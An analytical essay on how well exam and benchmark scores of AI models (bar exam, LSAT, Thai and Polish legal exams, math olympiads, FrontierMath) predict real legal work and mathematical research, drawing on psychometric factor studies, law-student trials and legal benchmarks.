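The evidence that scores predict job performance is weakest for the bar exam, the source of GPT-4's best-known exam result. *Putting the Bar to the Test*, by Scott, Goggin and colleagues, compared Nevada bar exam results with ratings of new lawyers by their supervisors, peers and judges. The scores had little relationship with the ratings. Nevada Lawyer (2023) describes the relationship for the multiple-choice part as "negligible, although positive", and reports much the same for the essays and practical tasks. Judges' ratings, however, correlated modestly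 with scores on those two written parts.

The study included only licensed lawyers, not people who failed the exam and never qualified. It is therefore good evidence that lawyers who pass with high scores are not much better than those who pass with low ones, but much weaker evidence about whether the people who failed would have made worse lawyers. An older column in The Bar Examiner concedes that passing does not guarantee success in practice, but defends the exam because admitting people who lack essential knowledge would put clients at risk. The Nevada ratings also do not show whether low scorers are more likely to face discipline for misconduct.

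The researchers were not neutral either. One of them, David Faigman, had criticised California's high pass mark in a 2017 newspaper article, according to UC Law SF, the law school where he works. Still, if scoring 298 rather than 270 is poor evidence that a person will be a better lawyer, it is unlikely to be good evidence of a model's legal ability.

### Why the link may not hold for models

An exam covers a small part of what a job requires. This is often enough when a person takes the exam, because the abilities it leaves out tend to come with the ones it tests. Someone who can find the flaw in an LSAT argument can usually also remember what a client said yesterday and notice when a document is missing, so the LSAT doesn't have to test for those abilities. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor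 typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

A model can have the skill an exam tests without the other abilities that usually accompany it in people. In 2024, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the LSAT than most people who take it, but an upgraded version completed far fewer of OSWorld's everyday computer tasks than people do. Nobody would expect that combination from a law school applicant. The best models caught up with people on those tasks by the end of 2025, but the LSAT score was no help in predicting when they would.

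Soon after GPT-4's release, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil that tests designed for people lack construct validity for bots, a point they credited to the linguist Emily Bender. They argued that a model has been trained on so many similar questions that it can answer with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. The bar exam also tests knowledge of the law more than practical skill, and knowledge is language models' greatest strength.

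They also took a stricter view of contamination than most researchers do. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so training on any exam questions, even ones that don't appear on the test, could make a model look more useful than it is.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell changed some details of a business school exam question in a way that would not fool a person, and ChatGPT got it wrong. But someone who gave GPT-4 the same prompt reported that it answered correctly every time.

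In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) suggest that the bar exam is meant to measure how well prepared a lawyer is to serve clients. This assumes that people who learn the tested skills can apply them to a wider range of tasks. They find the assumption somewhat doubtful for people and unfounded for models, which may reach the right answer through shortcuts.

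They also point out that some legal work is much easier to check than the rest. Sorting requests for advice by area of law has a right answer, but good lawyers can reasonably choose different strategies when drafting a court filing. The work that would change the profession most if AI could do it is also the hardest to evaluate. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, so it is more like sorting requests than drafting filings.

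The claim about shallow reasoning has become less convincing, because models have since come close to full marks on an LSAT published after their training and reached the gold-medal standard on new olympiad problems. The rest of the argument still holds. However well a model reasons, a multiple-choice paper can't show whether it would ask a client for a missing fact, because the question supplies all the facts. Some of the criticism is of the bar exam itself, and the Nevada results suggest that it applies to people as well.

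### How one factor can explain many scores

The main reply to this argument is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, was almost as high (0.68) as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79). If one general ability explains all these scores, an exam could indicate how much of it a model has, even if its questions look nothing like the work the model would do.

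Researchers look for such an ability with a latent-variable model, which explains scores that they can see by a quantity that they can't. In the simplest version, with every test put on the same scale, a model's score on test i is:

score_i = λ_i × G + e_i

G is the model's general ability. The loading λ_i measures how strongly test i reflects G, and e_i is everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to G, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

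A researcher works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. In this example, the first test's squared loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. A test's squared loading is also the share of the differences in its scores that G explains. The shares for the three tests are 81%, 64% and 49%, an average of 65%. Three tests give three correlations and three unknown loadings, so the formula will usually fit whether or not a general ability exists. With ten tests, ten loadings have to reproduce 45 correlations, and a bad fit would show that one factor is not enough.

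Some of the studies below use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, and it does not account separately for errors specific to one test.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns (2025), describes earlier studies by Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024), and Ruan and colleagues. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also analyses 156 models.

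| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 33% (of what the tests share) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of what the tests share) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

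The percentages are not strictly comparable, because with only five tests the largest component would explain at least 20% of the variance even if the tests had nothing in common. Burnell and colleagues preferred three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, but their analysis covered only 29 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in which models existed at the time and to benchmark sets too narrow to cover the full range of mental tasks.

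*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single general factor, though some smaller correlations between benchmarks remain after accounting for it. MMLU and GSM8K, for instance, correlate more strongly than the general factor predicts, probably because MMLU contains science and mathematics questions.

The general factor is well established as a description of benchmark scores, but researchers disagree about what it is. Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" described it better than "intelligence". *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats it partly as a fault in the benchmarks, which may all measure the same thing, and introduces tests of more basic mental skills.

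### Release date and model size

Range restriction makes correlations among law students too low, whereas correlations among language models are often too high because the samples span several years of rapid progress. If children aged five to fifteen take a vocabulary test and run a race, their results will correlate strongly because older children do better at both. Similarly, a 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

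Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. For each of five benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, he fitted a straight line to scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. But models that scored above the line on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others, with an average correlation of 0.71. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date accounts for some of it but far from all. Both figures are rough because there were only 19 models.

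Kearns examined model size, using data from a public leaderboard of downloadable models. The models had taken 19 sets of questions on subjects such as sarcasm, logical deduction and working out dates. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted each score for the model's number of parameters. In a standard factor analysis, one factor dominated, and size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concluded that the supposed general ability is mostly a proxy for size.

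That conclusion seems too strong. Kearns's preferred analysis differs from the standard one by including model size and assuming an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. It replaces the dominant factor with three, which explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But Kearns also ran the S-shaped version without size and got 41%, 37% and 14%, so the S-shaped curve, rather than model size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

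Kearns's prediction test is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the factor is only size. Kearns hid one set of questions at a time, fitted each method to the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared errors, on a transformed scale and not in percentage points, were:

| Information used | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
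| Principal components of the other scores | 1.47 |
| Kearns's preferred model | 1.16 |

The other scores predicted the hidden scores much better than model size did, which suggests that they reflect more than size. The advantage of Kearns's method over principal components is much less certain, because it was not statistically significant and about 70% of it came from a single set of questions.

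The sample of 4,395 provides less evidence than its size suggests, because many models on such leaderboards are slight variations of others. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the same leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones. The leaderboard stopped taking entries in March 2025, partly because its tests did not cover newer models' reasoning, so the results may not hold for today's best models.

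### What the general factor leaves out

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. Across four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. The last figure comes from only four models, too few to establish a trend. Range restriction may also have contributed. When every new model scores near the maximum, the remaining differences are small and depend more on chance, so correlations fall even if developers have not specialised.

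Krakauer's other evidence is what remains of the scores after he subtracts the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks then turned negative, with an average of −0.24, which he reads as a sign of specialised abilities under the general one. But arithmetic alone would produce almost the same result. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in his general factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders must then add up to about zero, so low ones must offset any high one. If five remainders vary equally and add up to zero, their average correlation is −1/4.

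The exceptions were MATH, which still correlated with the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K, whose simpler arithmetic problems still correlated with a coding test. That suggests some difference between solving hard problems and carrying out routine steps.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern in a larger collection of benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variation in scores. Models scored high on a second component, of borderline significance, if they were good at carrying out computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, which had apparently not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

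Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything when it improves, or many separate abilities that rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

If a single ability underlies a model's performance on different tasks, a better LSAT score should mean better legal work, even if no developer has trained a model for legal work. If there are many separate abilities, the two will improve together only while developers work on both. Training a model heavily on LSAT questions could then raise its score without improving its legal work.

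Neither explanation fully answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because factor studies compare models only with one another. An ability that every model lacks does not vary between models, so it can't appear in the results, however important it is to a lawyer. A strong general factor is evidence that a model scoring 170 on the LSAT is probably better at most things than one scoring 150, but not that it can do what a person who scores 170 can do.

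The factor also depends on which tests researchers include. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes the quantity behind such indexes as a tendency to get high scores across benchmarks, which is related to ability but not the same thing. Neither Krakauer's five benchmarks nor Kearns's 19 sets of questions include a full LSAT or bar exam, let alone a lawyer's casework. Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that developers have not prepared them for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks would count as unusual.

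## Bar exam and LSAT scores compared with legal work

GPT-4 passed the US bar exam in March 2023, so forecasters now have more than three and a half years of later evidence. Since then, researchers have given models legal exams from other countries, let law students use models as assistants, compared models with practising lawyers and asked them to produce complete legal documents.

### Legal exams in Thailand and Poland

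If GPT-4's bar exam pass reflected general legal ability, newer and stronger models should do well on other legal exams. In early 2026, eight models and 42 people preparing for the Thai bar exam took a mock paper with three essay questions on civil and commercial law.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) avoided several weaknesses of GPT-4's bar result. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote new questions, which could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers put the models' answers in the same kind of booklet that people used and shuffled all the booklets together. The examiners did not know that any candidate was a model. Each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question.

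Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30, one point less than the best human candidate. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and the other five models scored between 8 and 12. The pass mark was 15. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count two passes among the models, but three models in their table scored above 15. That is a pass rate of 38% (3 of 8), almost the same as the human rate of 36% (15 of 42).

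The totals also depend on the examiner. All three examiners marked a sample of 15 answers, including three that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave those three answers 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. GPT-5.4 Pro passed by one point, so a different examiner could easily have failed it.

Models did worse on an exam for the Polish National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. This exam is for specialists, and applicants need at least five years' relevant experience. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models take the 2025 paper under the same time limits as people. It has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written judgment, which needs 50 marks out of 100 to pass. The models could search a collection of laws and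 past rulings, but human candidates had to rely on memory. The official examining committee marked the judgments, and the researchers then had GPT-4o mark them too:

| Model | Multiple choice | Judgment, marked by the committee | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 70% | 8 | 85 |

Claude's multiple-choice score is low because it ran out of time after answering 30 questions, 20 of them correctly. All three models failed the written part. The committee gave each of them zero out of 30 for its use of the law, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28 for the same criterion. Claude cited articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 relied on irrelevant rulings, although its judgment looked almost professional.

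The Polish study probably underestimates what the best models of 2025 could do, because it didn't include a dedicated reasoning model such as o3, which did well on the University of Maryland's law exams that year. But it shows that a model's multiple-choice and written results can differ widely on the same exam. Karp and colleagues cite similar results from Brazil, where models did well enough on the bar exam's multiple-choice stage to advance but did badly at drafting a legal petition.

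### Trials with law students

Lawyers who use AI mostly work alongside it, so several trials have measured how much it helps them. In an early experiment with law school exams, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped students with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays.

The first randomised trial on realistic legal tasks also used GPT-4. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to work with or without the model, then graded their work without knowing who had used it. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

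A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), found clearer improvements. It compared o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with Vincent AI, a product that looks up legal sources before it answers. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the AI researcher Sam Manning led the trial, which involved 127 students, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, assigned at random (Michigan Law, 2025).

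Students produced better work with AI on four of the six tasks. Productivity rose on five, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent. Using o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but also introduced some hallucinations (invented facts or sources). Students who used Vincent made about as many such errors as students without AI.

o1 helped students more than GPT-4 did, and it also did better on the LSAT, getting almost every question right, while GPT-4 scored 163. But the two trials used different tasks, and students may have become better at using AI between them.

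A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota shows that the benefit of AI also depends on the user. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 students first had to synthesise a set of legal materials. Those with AI did 50% to 70% better and finished sooner. Those who had used AI also did better on the next task, analysing a client's problem, although nobody could use AI for it. Everyone then used AI to revise a memo. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. Experienced lawyers may therefore gain less from AI than these trials suggest, since every trial tested students.

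AI can also be useful on legal tasks that require only a small part of a lawyer's skills. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector, and found that the court should have refused 4% outright.

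Researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the case file, which averages about 55 pages. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The benefit was largest for requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62%. The students had more time than court staff do, so the assistant might help more in a real court.

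### AI products compared with lawyers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared legal AI products with lawyers in February 2025. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* used questions and documents from large law firms. The lawyers had two weeks and did not know they were part of a test. Scores are percentages:

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1 | 94.8 |
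| Summarising documents | 50.3 | 77.2 |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7 | 77.8 |
| Extracting information | 71.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Marking changes to contracts | 79.7 | 65.0 |
| Researching company filings | 70.1 | 55.2 |

The four-point lead on extracting information is within the margin of error. The comparison also favours AI, because companies chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw their results before publication. Only one product remained in the test on company filings. Even so, AI's leads of more than 20 points on three tasks that law firms pay for are too large to dismiss.

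In Vals AI's *VLAIR* follow-up on legal research, lawyers and AI products answered 200 questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT and three specialist products scored 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for the lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI. The lawyers may have lost marks because their short answers sometimes left out points the marking scheme required. They still did better than the AI products on four of the ten question types, particularly where the answer depended on context or judgment.

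Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes a 2026 experiment that also compared AI with experts. Law professors often preferred AI answers to human-written ones. Like the Vals research questions, the experiment tested separate answers rather than a whole case.

### Complete legal documents

The legal technology company Harvey has built the Legal Agent Benchmark, which is closer to a junior lawyer's assignments than the exams are. For each task, a model receives a folder of files and must produce a finished document. In one task, it reads the contracts of a company for sale, finds every clause that a change of ownership would affect, and writes a report for the team handling the deal. A model passes a task only if it meets every requirement on a detailed list.

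Gemini 4 Argon had the best result in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, dated 19 November 2026, passing 27.1% of 120 private tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 5.0%. But Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual requirements, and GPT-6.2 Astra 94.6%.

The scoring rule explains most of this gap. Suppose a task has 35 requirements and a model meets each one with the same probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of passing the task is p³⁵:

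| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 35 |
|---|---|
| 94.6% | 14% |
| 96.3% | 27% |
| 99.0% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

The number 35 is an assumption that fits Gemini 4 Argon's result, but it also nearly fits GPT-6.2 Astra's. If it is roughly right, a gain of less than three percentage points on individual requirements could raise the share of completed tasks from 27% to 70%.

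Bar exams allow far more mistakes. GPT-4 got almost a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong and still passed comfortably. A report that missed a quarter of the risky clauses in a company's contracts could cost the company's buyer a lot of money. Harvey's rule may be too strict, because a supervising lawyer can often add one missing point in a few minutes. Vals AI gives no score for human lawyers, who would probably not pass every task either.

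Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade these documents. Their grades should be treated with caution, because GPT-4o marked the failed Polish judgments generously. But Harvey's graders are newer, and they check specific requirements instead of judging a document's overall quality.

Progress on the benchmark seems fast, but changes in the test make it hard to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that in July Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 27.1% four months later, but Artificial Analysis had used its own software and grader, so the two scores don't show that the best result nearly doubled.

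### What the exams leave out

Candidates for the practical part of the bar exam receive all the legal materials they need, whereas practising lawyers have to find the relevant cases themselves and check that they exist. Vals AI reported in 2025 that lawyers and other practitioners worldwide were known to have made over 370 court submissions in which AI had invented citations or got the law wrong. This total excludes errors that nobody noticed, and it can't be converted into an error rate without knowing how many submissions people prepared with AI.

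A study that Karp and colleagues cite found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from commercial legal research tools, even though those tools search legal sources before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* reports that Harvey's studies found hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer. The newer version of the test, v1.1, gives no credit to a document with a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

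Exam questions are also short. An LSAT passage takes a few minutes to read, while some documents in Vals AI's first study ran to 900 pages. Legal work can require finding every relevant passage, a skill that multiple-choice questions rarely test because the candidate can stop after finding the one right answer. When Vals AI asked for every passage that disclaimed a warranty in one set of documents, the right answer had three clauses. Every product found at least one, but none found all three.

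The facts in an exam question never change, whereas in a real case a client may remember something important months later, or a new document may contradict the client's account. Harvey's benchmark doesn't test how a model handles such changes either, since the model has all the files from the start.

Exams also leave out most of a lawyer's dealings with people. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States. The interviewees thought AI could help most with reviewing evidence, including large collections of digital records, less with legal research and communicating with clients, and least with courtroom work and defence strategy. These are opinions rather than test results, but they cover much of the job that an exam score doesn't. *Caveat Lector* made a similar point in 2024 about GPT-4's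 bar result, noting that the model answered questions about evidence and contract law but did not have to question a witness or draft a contract.

Good lawyers also know when they are unsure. The LSAT does not penalise guessing, but a lawyer who guesses may harm a client. In the July 2025 research test, ChatGPT reported eight times that it could not find the right source. It often answered from memory anyway, and Vals AI sometimes gave those answers partial credit.

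Models may have become better at detecting faulty questions. One of Vals AI's questions named the wrong jurisdiction by accident, and three of the four AI products detected the error, as did the lawyers. This is only one question, but it is evidence against the argument in *Caveat Lector* that language models can't challenge a user's mistaken assumption.

### Whether exam rank matches rank on legal tasks

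A law firm choosing between today's leading models would learn almost nothing from their LSAT scores. LegalBench, a collection of short legal tasks such as classifying a contract clause or stating a rule, separates the same models much more clearly. This table sets Ku's results on the April 2025 LSAT beside the scores in Vals AI's *LegalBench*, from October 2026:

| Model | LSAT, correct answers of 77 | LegalBench |
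|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 77 | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76 | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 84.3% |

Kimi has the best LSAT score and the second-lowest LegalBench score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.3%, only three points above GPT-3.5. DeepSeek V3, the non-reasoning model behind R1, scored 80.8%, so R1 may have lost marks for something other than legal ability, such as the format of its answers. Vals AI also tested Claude Opus 4 with its extended thinking switched off.

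LegalBench is more like an exam than a lawyer's caseload, so its ranking may not carry over to Harvey's longer tasks. Vals AI ranks models on both tests, and the rank correlation is about 0.8 across the 11 models that appear under the same name in both rankings. But Mercor also ran Harvey's benchmark, and the rank correlation between its results, published as *Harvey LAB*, and LegalBench is about zero across the 17 models they share.

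This difference seems to come more from the choice of models than from how each company ran the benchmark. Kimi K3 scored 12.9% in Vals AI's run and 14.9% in Mercor's, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 10.8% and 11.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most extreme mismatch. It ranks fifth on LegalBench and tied for first among the models on the Thai exam, but scored 0.1% in Mercor's run. Among the other 16 models, the correlation is still only about 0.15.

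General tests of professional work don't reliably predict the legal ranking either. OpenAI's GDPval contains tasks from many occupations, and Claude Opus 5.5 comes first in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*. But in Vals AI's run of Harvey's benchmark, it passed 9.2% of tasks and came 29th out of 44. Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's general index that month, came 37th. Under Harvey's rule, a model that repeatedly makes one small mistake can fail many tasks, so its rank may understate its usefulness to a lawyer who checks its work.

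Exam scores are more informative for comparing models of different generations. GPT-3.5 failed the bar exam and GPT-4 passed. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, also scored higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, with 80.5% compared with 64.4%.

### How long legal work lagged behind the exams

The main results in date order show how the time between exam success and useful work varied:

| Date | Exam or work | Result |
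|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Exam | GPT-4 passes the US bar exam |
| September 2024 | Exam | o1 answers almost all LSAT questions correctly |
| November 2024 | Work | A published trial finds that GPT-4 makes law students faster but barely improves quality |
| February 2025 | Work | AI products beat lawyers on four of seven tasks |
| March 2025 | Work | A published trial finds better work with AI on four of six tasks |
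| July 2025 | Work | AI products outscore lawyers on research questions |
| Early 2026 | Exam | Three of eight models reach the pass mark on a mock Thai bar exam |
| July 2026 | Work | Claude Fable 5 passes 14.2% of Harvey's tasks |
| November 2026 | Work | Gemini 4 Argon passes 27.1% in a different version of the test |

GPT-4 itself made students faster, so there was essentially no lag between its exam scores and gains in speed. Casetext, whose staff had helped test GPT-4 on the bar exam, launched its legal assistant the same month GPT-4 came out. AI products beat lawyers on some document tasks within 23 months and on research questions within 28 months. For complete assignments without supervision, the lag has reached 44 months and is still growing.

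The 23 and 28 months are upper limits, since the products may have reached that level before anyone tested them. The 23-month delay also falls to five months when counted from o1's LSAT result instead of GPT-4's bar result. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume a two-year delay for the next exam or profession.

People who took GPT-4's bar exam pass as an early signal were right about the direction of progress. AI was soon helping with legal work, later models helped more, and by 2025 AI products were beating lawyers on some tasks. *Caveat Lector* looks too pessimistic. Months before o1's near-perfect LSAT score, it cited a growing consensus that larger language models would not learn to reason.

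GPT-4's bar exam pass was a poor guide to how soon AI could work without a lawyer. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 ranked in the top 10% made it seem close to replacing lawyers, but Martínez corrected its rank to closer to the 62nd percentile among first-time takers. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that people are most likely to be over-optimistic about the tasks that would change the profession most. Results on Harvey's benchmark support this warning, since even the best model omits something from nearly three-quarters of its documents.

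Martínez estimated that GPT-4 ranked far lower on the written half of the bar exam than on the multiple-choice half. The written half is closer to what lawyers do, so its score, though uncertain, was a more realistic guide for forecasters to how much models still had to improve.

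## Competition scores compared with mathematical research

Language models' legal work lagged well behind their bar exam results, but their mathematical research followed contest success much faster. In March 2023, GPT-4 did badly on two school mathematics contests. Forty-three months later, an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists in theoretical computer science had worked on for years.

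Each stage from the AMC to research adds a demand. The AMC and the AIME require only a final answer, while an olympiad requires a full proof of something the organisers can already prove. Researchers work on statements that nobody has proved, some of them false, and must decide which are worth the effort.

### Numerical answers

Eighteen months after GPT-4 scored lower on the AMC 10 than a blank paper would have, o1 averaged 74% on the harder AIME. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future*, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored 96.7%, which usually meant missing a single question. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported 100% on the 2025 AIME without tools, though the contest was ten months old by then.

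Small, cheap models scored not far below GPT-5 on the 2025 AIME. Balunovic and colleagues measured 95.0% for GPT-5, 89.2% for gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, and 85.0% for GPT-5 nano. All three scores are above the 84.4% that marks the top 1% of human entrants. GPT-5's lead over gpt-oss-20b was 5.8 percentage points on the AIME and 17.5 on CMIMC, a harder university-run contest that is also marked only on final answers.

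### What a proof adds

Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO shows how much easier an answer can be than a proof. Contestants had to find every positive whole number k for which

(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3, which gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Anyone can guess from this that the answer is the even numbers, and the guess is right. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n, which nobody can do by checking cases.

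In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave that year's USAMO to 11 reasoning models. Each model attempted all six problems four times. Four graders with experience of national olympiad teams or team selection marked the proofs. Two graders marked each problem, which was worth seven points. No model averaged more than 0.3 points on Problem 5.

| Model | Average score out of 42 | Percentage |
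|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% |
| The other seven models | 0.9 to 2.0 | 2% to 5% |

o3-mini came last with 0.9 points, although it had scored 86.7% on that year's AIME. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on the AIME, less than a point more, but earned 11 times as many points for its proofs. A forecaster with only the AIME scores would have thought the two models equally good at mathematics.

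The models' arithmetic was generally sound. Their most common fault was bad logic, such as calling a crucial step trivial or assuming that a pattern in small cases always holds. They also tended to try the same wrong strategy on every attempt. Petrov and colleagues attribute part of this to training that rewards a final answer in a marked box. On Problem 5, for example, Alibaba's QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then put only 2 in the box.

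USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so the low scores don't by themselves show that writing proofs was the obstacle. Better evidence comes from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of more than 5,000 model-written proofs graded by people. Some of its problems also have a final answer, so researchers could compare answers and proofs on the same problems. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that a correct answer was a poor guide to whether the proof was valid. Across the whole corpus, 43% of the proofs were correct.

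### How quickly proofs improved

Four months after that USAMO, unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI did not officially enter, but its researcher Alexander Wei said, as quoted by The Independent, that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet.

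DeepMind had come close to gold in 2024, but experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then ran for two to three days. The 2025 system read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that DeepMind had given the system extra training, a collection of good solutions and hints on approaching olympiad problems. Most users' models did not have this help.

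In the summer of 2025, public models did much worse than unreleased systems on the same olympiad. Balunovic and colleagues tested six public models. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and picked the best in a knockout tournament that it judged itself. GPT-5 did best with 16 points, three short of a bronze medal.

That gap closed within a year. On the 2026 USAMO, *Beyond Benchmarks* reports 95% for GPT-5.4 and 98% for GPT-5.5. Automatic grading also improved. In 2025, o3-mini gave its own USAMO proofs 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. A year later, GPT-5.4's marks for three leading models were all within one percentage point of the final human-checked scores. Better graders probably helped models learn to write proofs, because developers can reward good proofs in training only if they can recognise them.

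In July 2026 AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad for the first time, and only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath covers modern research mathematics, but its problems have known answers. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run Python programs while it works and submits its answer as a short piece of code. It does not have to write a proof, so in that respect FrontierMath is closer to the AIME than to an olympiad.

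Scores on Tier 4, the hardest set, rose from 13% to 98% in about a year:

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
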